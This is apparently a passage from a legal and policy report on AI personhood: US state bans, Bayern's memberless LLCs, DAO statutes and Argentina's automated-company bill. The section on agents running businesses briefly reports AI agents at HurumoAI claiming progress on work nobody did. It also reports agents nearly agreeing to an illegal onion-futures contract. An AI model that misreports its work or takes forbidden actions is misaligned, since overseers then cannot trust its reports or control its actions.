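When a colleague asked for examples of harm in other states, Nichols described a planned brothel in Texas whose owners "were getting ready to give workers' rights" to its robots. A Canadian company had announced such a business in Houston in 2018, and the city council quickly banned it, but Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed rights for the robots. Nichols's other examples were an oak tree in Georgia that is said to own itself and an orangutan in Florida. An Argentine court had declared the orangutan a person, but an appeal court cancelled that part of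 the ruling.

*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary opposing the bans, calls AI "almost an afterthought" in these early bills. The timing fits, since Idaho's governor signed the state's ban eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's ban, said the idea came from constituents and that at first "I honestly just laughed". KSL's *What is a person?* reports that he described two cases to a House committee in January 2024, an elephant in a New York zoo and a river in Brazil. He also complained about campaigners who object to how farmers breed dairy cows, and none of his examples involved AI.

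Utah had an active campaign for the state to recognise the Great Salt Lake's right to exist and appoint someone to speak for it. The lake had shrunk to a record low in 2022. Brooks said he had not written the bill with the lake in mind, but High Country News' *Rights of nature laws take root in the West* describes the law as a pre-emptive ban that followed the writer Terry Tempest Williams's public case for the lake's personhood. Some supporters saw it the same way. An article in Mind Matters (2024), which had warned about the campaign, thanked legislators for noticing it and counted Utah as the fourth state with such a ban, after Ohio, Florida and Idaho.

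This background explains why Utah's list includes weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. A campaigner who loses a case for a lake might try again for the air above it, so the drafters named as much of the natural world as they could. AI is also on the list, though it isn't part of the natural world.

### Three texts, copied from state to state

Nearly all the bans and bills whose wording is public derive from one of three texts. The table shows the first state in which each text appeared.

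| Earliest version | Distinctive wording | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | "Environmental elements", AI, animals and inanimate objects | North Dakota, 2023; Oklahoma, 2026 |
| Utah, 2024 | Eleven categories, ending with members of any "taxonomic domain" that are not human | South Carolina, Missouri and Washington, 2025; Missouri again, 2026 |
| Missouri, 2025 | AI systems are "non-sentient entities" | Ohio, 2025; Wisconsin and Missouri, 2026 |

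North Dakota kept Idaho's four categories in the same order but turned the ban into a definition. Oklahoma's sponsor also kept the four categories, but moved AI to the front of the list, and kept a clause protecting existing legal persons such as companies. BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) lists the Oklahoma bill as dead since 14 May.

Rost wrote in The Regulatory Review that Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all use Utah's eleven categories and its definitions. He is right about the categories. The bill in the South Carolina General Assembly (2025) lists all eleven word for word. The summary of the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 721*, which its sponsor filed again for 2026 as *HB 2286*, lists them in the same order, with "species" in place of "domain". The categories include atmospheric gases, which drafters in four states are unlikely to have thought of independently.

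The definitions are nearly identical, but the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2029* (2025) adapts the text to local law. It refers to "a natural person" where Utah has "an individual", and it takes its definition of a government agency from an existing Washington statute.

In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights by 56.7 to 43.3 percent, according to My Everett News' *Everett Initiative Providing Legal Rights to Snohomish River Didn't Hold Up* (2025). The organisers had limited the measure to the city's own territory because a conflict over jurisdiction had contributed to the failure of Toledo's. The vote prompted Representative Hunter Abell to introduce a state bill that would ban AI personhood, which he called a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". The bill had its first reading on 27 February 2025, according to the Washington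 State Legislature's *Introduction of Bills* (2025).

Abell's bill did not pass, but local builders had already sued over the measure that gave the river rights. A judge struck the measure down in November 2025 because it went beyond what a city's voters can decide, according to The Herald's *Judge invalidates legal rights for Snohomish River approved by voters* (2025). The river's supporters said they would appeal.

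The third text has a different origin, since it is entirely about AI. Missouri's *HB 1462*, which Representative Amato sponsored in the 2025 session, and Ohio's bill from later that year have nearly the same provisions in the same order. Both list "value locked" among the labels that would not excuse a developer. That phrase is not an established term in law or AI research, so its use in both bills is good evidence of a shared draft. Two Missouri members filed the act again for 2026, as *HB 1746* and *HB 1769*.

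Rost suspects that the bans come from model legislation, meaning bills that an advocacy group writes for legislators in many states. Such bills are common in American politics and may well be the source here, but Rost names no group. Matching text proves copying, but it doesn't show who arranged it, since a legislator's staff can find Utah's statute online in minutes.

### What the newer sponsors say

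Sponsors of the newer bills talk most about blame. In remarks published by SAN, Cody Maynard of Oklahoma said AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would" and that he wanted a law in place early so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Adrielle Camuel of Kentucky is concerned about crime. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes the aim as ensuring that people cannot avoid criminal responsibility "just because they used artificial intelligence".

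Thad Claggett told Nick Evans of the Ohio Capital Journal that under his Ohio bill "the human is responsible before the court". By "the human" he often means the user. He added that if a company's software is correct, "we're not gonna blame them for somebody misusing their software".

The worry about blame makes sense as a warning about the future. Sital Kalantry, a law professor at Seattle University, told SAN that if the law made a self-driving car a person, someone it injured might be unable to hold the company that built it liable. But no state has proposed such a law, and a company cannot shift liability onto its software today. Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami thinks it matters more that some states have not settled whether a chatbot is a product or a service, since different liability rules apply to each.

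That gap came up in Ohio's hearings. The industry group TechNet argued that product liability law already covers negligent or defective design, and called the bill's new rules "an existential risk" for developers. Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity and privacy centre at Cleveland State University, replied that product liability generally does not cover software because software is not tangible. If Scott is right, a law that only denies AI personhood leaves injured people with the more serious problem, which is that they generally cannot bring a product liability claim over software.

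Marriage gets the most publicity. When the comedian Stephen Colbert mocked Claggett's bill on television, Claggett responded by showing a reporter a story about a woman in Japan who had married her AI boyfriend. Maynard has also mentioned people trying to marry AI companions. According to AI Frontiers, no jurisdiction recognises such marriages, so the Japanese ceremony had no legal force. Supporters of the Ohio bill do have a practical concern, which a one-line law on marriage would address. A spouse can often make medical and financial decisions for an incapacitated partner, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI does not want a company's chatbot to have that power.

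Claggett's most basic reason is religious. Asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the Christian doctrine that human beings bear the image of God. On this view, AI would never have inner experience, however much it improved. He told the Ohio Capital Journal that "it makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak", since a talking donkey would still not be human. In Utah, one of Brooks's constituents called his bill "a critical guardrail" for human uniqueness.

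People who want to reserve personhood for human beings have to explain why companies are legal persons. In 2022, Senator Michelle Stennett asked Nichols why Idaho should recognise companies as persons but refuse everything else that is not human. Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect companies. Brooks told Inside Climate News that his bill's intent was "to define personhood as a human being", although Utah's definition of "person" includes corporations. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, raises a similar difficulty about embryos. It notes that the states with bans on AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people, partly because of what embryos may become, and that some people expect AI to develop human characteristics too.

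A believer can answer that companies are convenient fictions and humans are not. This position is coherent and is a reason not to give AI human rights, but it does not explain why a legislature should never give an AI system the kind of status it gives a company.

### Opinion surveys

Surveys suggest that most Americans do not favour rights for AI, though the results depend heavily on the question. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to non-human minds, surveyed about 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023 and published the results in 2025. Even when the question assumed that the AI was sentient, only 38 percent supported legal rights for it. In 2023, 69 percent wanted to ban sentient AI.

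Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 838 US adults and 582 AI researchers in 2024 about AI systems with subjective experience. More people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Rost cites this survey for a 25 to 30 percent chance of such systems within a decade. The researchers' median was 25 percent, and the 30 percent came from the public.

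People also support some rights for robots more than others. Maartje de Graaf and colleagues, whom Liebman quotes, found that people were more willing to grant robots access to energy and updates than the right to vote or own property.

These surveys do not measure support for the bans. They covered rights for minds that can feel, but a state ban also rules out a narrow legal status for software that cannot feel, such as one that carries a duty to hold insurance. Both of the larger surveys also predate the bills of 2025 and 2026. Legislators had no better evidence of public opinion on personhood for rivers and lakes. In a Utah State University survey of 436 residents, about 60 percent favoured giving the Great Salt Lake its "own rights to water". That question was about water law, so the answers do not show whether the same people would have called the lake a person.

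### The campaign outside the legislatures

Public figures took up the subject after the first bans had passed. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published the essay *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person*. He feared that chatbots would soon seem so conscious that many people would campaign for AI rights, welfare and even citizenship, and he asked developers not to build systems that give this impression. A ban on personhood would not achieve this, because a chatbot can claim to be conscious whatever its legal status. Microsoft also sells AI systems, so it has an obvious interest in their remaining property.

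At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, and what they would do if another country did so first and its AI-run businesses wanted access to their markets. His questions reflect a fear of losing control, which sponsors of the state bans rarely discuss in detail. Critics of the bans take this fear seriously too. The AI Frontiers commentary concedes that a powerful AI system could use property and contracts to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense, and that if AI systems could vote, a company could create huge numbers of digital "persons".

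Opposition to AI personhood now crosses party lines. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, signed by people on the American left and right in early 2026, included a demand that AI systems receive no legal personhood. In *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, first published by The Epoch Times, Terjesen and Ryall (2026) write that legislators are drawing a line that "philosophy, law, and common sense all demand".

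*Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett 2026), written for the Institute for Family Studies, gives a better reason for acting early. Ehrett ties rights such as free speech to the created nature of human beings, but expects the law to recognise some form of AI personhood eventually, because courts reason by analogy and have already extended constitutional rights to companies. A legislator who finds this plausible has reason to ban AI personhood before judges start to recognise it. However, a state ban could not stop federal judges from interpreting the US Constitution, which is the source of most of the company rights Ehrett has in mind.

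The other side is small and mostly academic. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold them to account. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who work on the moral status of AI, think some systems may become conscious. Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the idea of AI-operated companies. None of them is asking a state to make today's chatbots legal persons, a step that the AI Frontiers commentary says is probably unwarranted.

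### Bans without a target

Nichols admitted in 2022 that nobody was campaigning for nonhuman personhood in Idaho, and called the bill "proactive". She may have overlooked the Nez Perce Tribe, which has a rights of nature law, but she was right that nobody there was campaigning for AI personhood. The campaigns in Utah and Washington were for a lake and a river, and Claggett's example of an AI marriage came from Japan. The closest thing to a real grant of legal status to an AI anywhere was the robot Sophia's citizenship in Saudi Arabia, which no American state needed to block.

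Acting early can be reasonable. Brooks warned that "if we don't get ahead of this", legislators would have the same arguments about personhood that they had already had about what a boy or a girl is. It is also easier to pass such a law before anybody has money at stake. However, the history of rights of nature suggests that waiting is fairly safe when a city makes the grant. Ohio's legislature overrode Toledo within months, and a court struck down Everett's grant without any new law. But no city seems likely to make an AI system a person. A business that wanted legal standing for its software would more probably register a company, perhaps in another state, and the bans may not apply to that.

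Legislators also risk little by supporting the bans. In the Idaho and Utah votes that Liebman counted, Democrats opposed the bans by 34 to 3, and only five Republicans voted against them. In 2026 Oklahoma's House passed a bill with the same four categories by 94 to 2, a margin that required the votes of many Democrats. Between those votes, chatbots had become familiar to almost everyone, and Oklahoma's sponsor presented the bill as a law about AI. Campaigners for lakes and animals came to testify in Utah, but in Liebman's account of the early hearings, no witness spoke for AI.

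## Can an AI system already operate through a company?

An AI system can already make a company's decisions in the United States, as long as a person or another company owns the business. The owner writes into the company's rules that the company will follow a program's decisions, and the law then treats the program's purchases as the company's own. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that the owner can then leave, and software can run the company with no people in it. No court appears to have ruled on such a company. Since 2018 a few legislatures have also written laws for organisations that run on code, though most of these laws are still designed for organisations with members.

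### Bayern's company without members

An LLC is flexible because its members settle most of its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern first used this flexibility to house software in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* and set out the method in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019):

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
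2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the machines that run the system and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members.

If Ana did this with her purchasing agent, the company would own the coffee machines and owe the wholesaler for them. Nobody inside the company could overrule the software. Bayern claims only that software can gain basic commercial powers this way, such as making contracts, owning property and going to court, and leaves constitutional rights aside. The software can be simple, but it needs a way to hire a lawyer, or the company will lose by default the first time somebody sues it. The founder could solve this by putting a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

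Nobody disputes that one person can form an LLC, although lawyers once regarded one-person companies as a loophole too. Whether a court would enforce the operating agreement is slightly more doubtful. Lauren Scholz's work on contracts that defer to algorithms suggests that a promise to follow whatever a program decides may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce vaguer promises than this, and that the drafter can add as much detail as a court might want. A court must also be able to verify the program's output. This is easy for a pricing formula but harder for a modern AI model, which may answer the same question differently on different days, so the company would need a reliable log of the model's decisions.

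LLCs can own all kinds of property, so transferring the machinery raises no legal difficulty. But Ana's agent probably runs on a model that belongs to an AI developer. In that case, her company could hold only an account with the developer, which the developer could close.

### What happens when the last member leaves

Most of the argument is about the founder's withdrawal. The Uniform Law Commission drafts model statutes for states to adopt. Under its *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014), a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The D.C. Code's *Events causing dissolution* has the same rule, with an exception if the people entitled to the company's payouts agree to bring in a new member. According to Bayern, more than twenty states base their LLC laws on the uniform act.

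Bayern answers that the 90-day limit is a default rule that applies only if the members have not chosen another. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and this one is not among them. The drafters' official comment supports this reading, because it treats every ground for dissolution as a default except dissolution by a court or the state. A founder could therefore use the operating agreement to remove the time limit before leaving.

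The argument is weaker in Delaware and New York, although Bayern also relies on New York's statute. Under the Delaware Code's *Dissolution* section, a company dissolves "at any time there are no members" unless a replacement joins within 90 days "or such other period" as the agreement sets. The New York State Senate's *Dissolution* (2014) page gives a similar rule, with a 180-day period. Bayern reads the New York wording as allowing a company to exist without members for as long as its agreement provides. But in both states the period is for finding a new member. Ana could set it at 100 years, but if nobody ever joined, a court could well decide that the company had dissolved on the day she left.

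Virginia's statute supports Bayern's argument better. It expressly mentions companies that have no members when they are formed, and it sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave. The uniform act also permits companies to begin without members. The drafters had in mind "shelf" companies, which a law firm registers and keeps until a client wants one, and Bayern accepts that these differ from a business that software runs indefinitely.

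Even after dissolving, the company would continue to exist while it wound up its affairs, which can take years. During that time it would settle its debts and could still sue and defend lawsuits. Someone would also have to notice the dissolution. Operating agreements are private, so the state would not know that Ana had left. In Delaware only a member or manager can apply to the Court of Chancery for a decree of dissolution, and Ana's company would have no members and perhaps no manager. The wholesaler could still sue the company over the invoice.

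### Scherer's objections

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the statutes do not allow any of this. According to Bayern, one objection is that New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Bayern points out that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets a company survive for a while after its last member has gone.

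Scherer also noticed that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her". The Federal Circuit relied on similar pronouns when it ruled that DABUS could not be an inventor. Such pronouns are weaker evidence in company law, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades and nobody thinks the wording forbids it.

The more basic objection is that courts would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it, whatever the wording. Bayern responds with an example in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that no human controls the owner. It is hard to see what they could sue for. Returning the house to the seller, who has already been paid, would be unfair, and unwinding millions of small sales by an online service would be stranger still.

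This shows that courts would probably not cancel past transactions, but not that they would let the company continue. A judge could let the sale of the house stand and order the company to wind up, which would protect the seller and still end the arrangement. Bayern is more convincing when he doubts that such a case would reach a judge quickly. The most likely challenger is an unpaid creditor or a state official, and a creditor would generally prefer the money.

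### Owners who cannot interfere

Bayern can get much the same result without an empty company. The founder could form two LLCs, put software in charge of each, make each company the sole member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would always have a member, so the 90-day rule would never apply. Delaware prevents corporations from voting their own shares through companies they control, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule. A critic writing for PBS calls the arrangement a loophole and fears that AI systems would gain freedom of speech through it. The fear has some basis because American companies have speech rights, but those rights would belong to the company, not the AI system.

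Alternatively, the company could have members who are unable to act. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers, each paid a small sum to join, and an operating agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. Paying 20 of them to vote no on everything would make change impossible. Four friends who had to agree unanimously would work nearly as well. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked company but rarely do. A New York court has held that the test is whether the company can still operate under its agreement, so a company whose software kept trading profitably would pass.

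A dishonest founder could name a false member. Bayern concludes that courts probably could not stop software from making contracts and owning property through companies, but accepts that legislators could repeal the statutes that make this possible.

The most conventional option is for an ordinary owner to stay but do nothing, which is clearly lawful. Ana could remain the only member of her LLC and let the agent make every decision. Bayern considers this arrangement fragile because Ana could rewrite the agreement or take the money whenever she liked. For anyone worried about uncontrolled software, her power to do so is an advantage.

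If one state allows companies without human control, the others will probably have to deal with them. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company registers governs its internal management, wherever it does business. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) therefore concludes that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent such companies.

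### Laws for organisations that run on code

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose rules and funds are run largely by code on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The code consists of smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically, for instance by releasing money once enough members have voted for it. Members usually vote with digital tokens and may never learn one another's names. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states have changed their business law to accommodate companies that operate entirely through code.

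| Place and year of law | What organisers create | Who may manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont, 2018 | An LLC that elects "blockchain-based" status in its articles | Members, or blockchain technology "in whole or in part" |
| Wyoming, 2021 | An LLC whose articles declare it a DAO | Members or a smart contract; since 2022, members alone or together with smart contracts |
| Tennessee, 2022 | An LLC whose articles declare its decentralised status | Members or a smart contract |
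| Marshall Islands, 2022 | An LLC that registers as a DAO | Members or an algorithm |
| Utah, 2023 | A separate legal entity for DAOs | Members, through the DAO's own code and bylaws |
| Wyoming, 2024 | A nonprofit association of at least 100 members | Members, who can appoint administrators |

Wyoming came closest to putting software formally in charge. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) gave management of an "algorithmically managed" company to its smart contract, which also overrode most of the company's articles where the two conflicted. The company still needed at least one member and a registered agent to receive official letters and lawsuits in the state. Its organisers had to put "DAO" or a similar label in its name and file a public identifier for the smart contract. The statute allowed "any person" to form such a company,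 member or not, so an AI agent could fill in the form but could not itself form the company.

The Wyoming Legislature reversed this after eight months. Its *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) removed the algorithmically managed type. The current *Management* section of the Wyoming Statutes gives management to the members, or to "the members and any applicable smart contracts". The legislative staff's summary, *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, describes the change as a clarification, but it removed the only clause that had given a program full management of a company.

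The amendment also added a test of human control. Under the Wyoming Statutes' *Dissolution* section, a DAO must dissolve if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person", if all its members withdraw, or if it does nothing for a year. Any interested party can ask a court to dissolve it, and the court must do so if one of these events has happened. These rules block Bayern's empty company and his pair of companies that own each other, for businesses that register as DAOs. They do not apply to other Wyoming LLCs, so a founder who wanted no human in control could avoid them by forming an ordinary LLC and not mentioning the software. A DAO's articles do not have to name the controlling person.

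Registering a DAO in Wyoming is easy. According to the Wyoming Secretary of State's guide *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO)* (2022), online filers choose "Limited Liability Company" and then pick the DAO designation from a drop-down list.

Tennessee's law resembles Wyoming's first version. According to the law firm Proskauer, Utah's act goes further than either because it does not put the DAO inside an LLC. The Marshall Islands lets people anywhere in the world form DAO companies there. Vermont's blockchain companies must explain in their operating agreements how they use the blockchain and how they will respond to a security breach.

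Few groups used the early company forms for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). In July 2022 the law firm Kramer Levin found fewer than five registrations in Tennessee. Wyoming had the most registrations of the three states it compared, but none of the best-known DAOs had registered there, and the firm could not tell how many of the registered companies were active DAOs. Some commentators advised against using the new forms.

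Wyoming's 2024 law suits large groups of token holders better because it does not force them into a company. The *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (Wyoming Legislature, 2024) defines an administrator as a person whom the members authorise to carry out tasks "at the direction of the membership". Fortune (2024) wrote that the state's biggest challenge would be persuading existing DAOs to adopt the new structure. The investment firm a16z crypto planned to make adoption a condition of future investments. One large group, the token holders of the Uniswap exchange, voted in 2025 to adopt the structure.

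None of these laws fits an AI agent well. Wyoming defines a smart contract as code that relies on a blockchain, so an AI model running on an ordinary server does not qualify. A DAO could let a smart contract act on an AI model's output, but its members must still be able to change the smart contract.

### DAOs that did not register

Groups that skip registration can still be sued and penalized. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform. The platform's founders had transferred control to token holders, partly in the hope that regulators could not reach it. A federal judge in California held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. In 2023, after nobody appeared to defend it, the judge ordered it to pay a penalty of about $640,000.

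Two other rulings treated DAOs as possible general partnerships, whose partners are personally liable for the business's debts. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users who had lost money in a theft sued the holders of the tokens that controlled the platform, and the judge allowed the partnership claim to proceed. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another judge found it plausible that three large investors were partners because of their part in running the DAO. One was Andreessen Horowitz, the parent of a16z crypto. Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the claimant's facts are true, so neither decided who was liable.

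Miles Jennings of a16z crypto told Fortune that a group that avoids registering in one place is "actually subjecting" itself to "all jurisdictions". People who jointly launch a trading agent and share its profits without forming a company run the same risk, and each of them might owe everything the agent owes. But a partnership needs at least two persons, so these rulings would not help the creditors of an agent with no people behind it.

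### Agents in charge of real businesses

In the best-documented cases of AI agents running businesses, people own the business and handle its legal matters. In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, choosing stock, setting prices and emailing suppliers. Claude sold some goods below cost, and the shop lost money. Staff at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner, did the physical work. In a later phase, with a second AI agent as chief executive, the agents were ready to agree to a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price, until a person pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures.

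The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up called HurumoAI in 2025 and filled the other posts, including chief executive, with AI agents. The agents reported progress on work nobody had done. Kolt's founder, who assigned market research and an investor pitch to a team of agents, is in the same position as Ratliff. If the pitch succeeded, the company would be the party to the investment contract, even if an agent negotiated it.

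A founder can delegate most, but not all, of the paperwork to an agent. A company applying for a federal tax number must normally name a human being as its "responsible party", and a bank opening an account for a company has to identify an individual who controls it. These rules probably obstruct Bayern's empty company more than the 90-day rule does, because a company needs a bank account more often than it needs to go to court. But the founder could open the account and then withdraw from the company, and software that holds cryptocurrency may not need a bank. In March 2025 the US Treasury also stopped requiring companies formed in the United States to report their owners to a federal register, which would have been a natural place to look for companies that no person owns or controls.

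### Whether personhood bans reach these companies

A law that denies AI personhood does not by itself stop a company from acting on an AI system's decisions. The company is the legal person that signs the contract and owes the money, and its operating agreement uses the AI system's output much as an employment contract might use a formula to set a bonus. A Utah court that enforces the company's contract does not recognise the software as having any rights. Idaho's ban also protects the kinds of entity that state law recognised before July 2022, including LLCs.

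The contrary argument has some force against a company with no members. Utah forbids its courts to recognise legal personhood in AI, and someone could argue that a company with only software inside it is the software under another name. The argument fails if Ana is still a member, and it would be awkward in Utah, whose legislature created a legal entity for code-based organisations a year before it passed the ban. Tennessee's new definition of "person" also excludes software, while its earlier DAO law lets a smart contract manage a company. The two laws can coexist because a program can manage a company without being a person if a specific statute gives it that role.

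To close the gap, legislators would have to regulate who controls companies. Ohio's stalled bill would partly do this by barring AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. Delaware already requires corporate directors to be natural persons (*How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), and a state could extend that rule to LLC managers. That would stop LLCs from openly appointing software as a manager, but a human manager could still comply while signing whatever the AI system recommended.

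Wyoming's test of control is better because it does not depend on titles, and a legislature could apply it to every LLC with one amendment. It would cover the 1,000 powerless members as well as the empty company. But the statute does not define "control". If Ana can switch the agent off but has not looked at its orders for a year, she probably still controls the company, and a stricter reading would threaten many ordinary owners who leave everything to a hired manager. Bayern objects to such rules in general, arguing that no clear line separates software that runs a business from people who run it by following procedures.

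In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki objected to Bayern's companies on policy grounds and thought that human survival might depend on rejecting Bayern's argument. Arbel and colleagues report that LoPucki wanted to ban algorithms from running businesses outright, because he expected such businesses to be useful mostly for crime. They instead propose a new "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run and identifiable human beings would have to own. It could act only by presenting a secure digital certificate, so anyone dealing with it could trace its contracts to the owners. This would rule out companies with no members but still let software run companies that have them. Brensing (2026) goes further and proposes a limited form of legal personhood in which AI systems would operate through special-purpose companies in a two-tier structure.

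Each of these rules would need to deal with companies formed elsewhere. Wyoming's DAO law does this crudely by barring the secretary of state from authorising out-of-state DAOs to do business there. That would not stop an ordinary Virginia LLC that never mentioned its software. Arbel and colleagues doubt that businesses would voluntarily adopt the type of corporation they propose, so they would make it a condition of access to American markets and to the computing power that AI systems need.

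## What would Argentina's bill on companies run by AI change?

Argentina's bill would let a company register as an automated company, one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents without needing employees. The company would be the legal person, as in Argentina today, and a human would still have to manage or represent it, although President Javier Milei has presented the bill as creating "non-human corporations". His government sent the bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. Senators held committee hearings on it in August, and there is no sign of a vote since.

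### The slogan and the text

The bill would replace the companies law of 1972 with 277 articles, most of them on ordinary matters such as share capital, accounts and shareholders' meetings. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, is its main sponsor in the government. The bill became known abroad through an opinion article Milei wrote for the Financial Times. Jaureguy (2026), in *Milei permitirá que "corporaciones no humanas" sean dirigidas por IA*, reports that Milei wanted to attract AI businesses by deregulating AI, cutting taxes and letting machines run companies.

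Journalists mostly repeated the slogan. PYMNTS ran the headline *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). In September the news agency EFE still described the bill as giving legal personality to AI, in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is dated the day before the bill went to Congress, and the Senate's version may differ in detail. Under article 14 of the draft, a company of any type counts as automated if it does business through autonomous algorithmic systems or AI agents and needs neither employees nor other "human resources" for its ordinary operation. An automated company must declare this in its statutes and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm its systems or agents cause.

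That possessive means the AI agents belong to the company and are not legal persons. Nothing in article 14 lets an agent own money or sign a contract in its own name.

The label would be useful to people who deal with the company, because they could tell from its name that software is in charge, but it would do little else. Article 14 sets no penalty for leaving the word out, and a business could avoid the definition by needing one employee. If Ana hired somebody to pack boxes, her company would arguably no longer be automated, although her purchasing agent would still make the same decisions.

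Since 2017, Argentines have been able to form one-person simplified companies, whose administrators can presumably already follow an AI system's advice. The bill's clearest change is in article 102, which expressly allows a company's management to use AI for "the adoption of decisions" as well as for routine tasks.

### Could a company exist with no human being in it?

Under the bill, a company run by AI could exist without human members. Article 1 requires "one or more persons" to form a company, but a person can be another company, and article 24 lets one single-member company belong to another. An AI agent could not be a member because it is not a person. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) therefore wrongly states in its summary that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders.

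A chain of companies normally has a human owner at the end, but Bayern's pair of companies that own each other would not. The 1972 law voids companies formed through reciprocal holdings, so the scheme would depend on how much of that rule the new law keeps. The draft blocks another of Bayern's routes, the false member, because articles 20 and 21 forbid front men and make them liable without limit.

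A company would need a human in office, at least under the general rules. Article 88 puts management in the hands of one or more human or juridical persons, and the post is "personal and non-delegable". If the administrator is itself a company, article 92 requires it to appoint one human to do the job permanently. A sole administrator normally needs a named substitute too, so someone running an automated company alone would have to find a second person willing to take over.

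The rules for simplified companies may leave one gap. Members can decide which bodies the company has, and the general rules on administrators apply only where the members have not agreed otherwise, so a founder could try to name a piece of software as the management body. The company would still need a representative, and article 257 mentions only human beings in that role. A court would probably reject this arrangement, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

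The draft also creates a separate type of company for DAOs, in articles 258 to 265, as several US states and the Marshall Islands have done. A DAO would run wholly or partly on its protocol, the technical and governance rules that determine how it works. Its founders would have to name:

- a promoter, who signs the founding document and need not hold any tokens
- at least one human legal representative, for every act that requires a human being
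- a compliance officer, chosen from the representatives, if the DAO has to register with Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency

Article 260 covers only representation, so the protocol could make the business decisions while the human representative signs what needs a signature, although some legal commentary describes the representatives as human administrators. This arrangement is much closer to Milei's slogan than the automated company is.

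The protocol must also keep a link between each token and the identity of its holder, or the registry can cancel the DAO's registration. An AI agent with a crypto wallet could not meet that requirement in its own name. But the specific grounds for dissolving a DAO do not include losing its last member, so a founder could argue, as Bayern does about American LLCs, that a DAO survives without members. That argument would be hard to win because Article 1 defines every company as one or more persons who contribute to a business.

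### Who would pay

Suppose Ana moves her business to Buenos Aires and registers it as an automated company, with herself as the only member and administrator. The agent places the same $50,000 order, and the company again has only $8,000.

The company owes the money. Article 18 would limit Ana's liability as a member, even for the company's unpaid wages and taxes. She is more exposed as an administrator. Article 102 preserves the administrators' duty to configure the AI system and supervise its results, and article 101 makes them liable for harm they cause carelessly or on purpose. If Ana gave the agent no spending limit and never looked at its orders, the wholesaler could claim that her neglect caused the loss.

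The claim would be hard to win. Administrators are never strictly liable under article 101 and do not guarantee the company's debts. The law also protects them when they make business decisions in good faith, with enough information and by a proper procedure. Courts would have to decide whether reading an AI system's recommendation counts as a proper procedure. Under article 112, outsiders can sue only for losses that an administrator causes them directly.

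The wholesaler might have a better chance under article 3, which lets a court disregard the company if someone uses it to frustrate other people's rights. The wholesaler would not have to prove that Ana meant to cheat anyone, but judges must apply the exception narrowly.

Someone injured by the company's AI, like Jonas with his scald, would have a simpler case against the company, since article 14 does not mention fault. Argentina's civil code already imposes strict liability for dangerous things and activities, so the improvement may be small. The draft also does not require the company to have insurance, and members can set its capital at any amount.

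The human beings behind a DAO carry less responsibility:

| | Automated company | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| The company's assets | Answer for its debts and for harm its AI causes | Answer for its debts and for harm, including whatever the protocol does automatically |
| Members | Risk what they promised to contribute | Risk what they promised to contribute |
| Human being in office | Administrator, liable for carelessness as well as intent | Representative, liable for intent, abuse of powers, or breaking the law, the statutes or instructions |
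| Promoter | No such role | Liable for the obligations of setting up, until registration |

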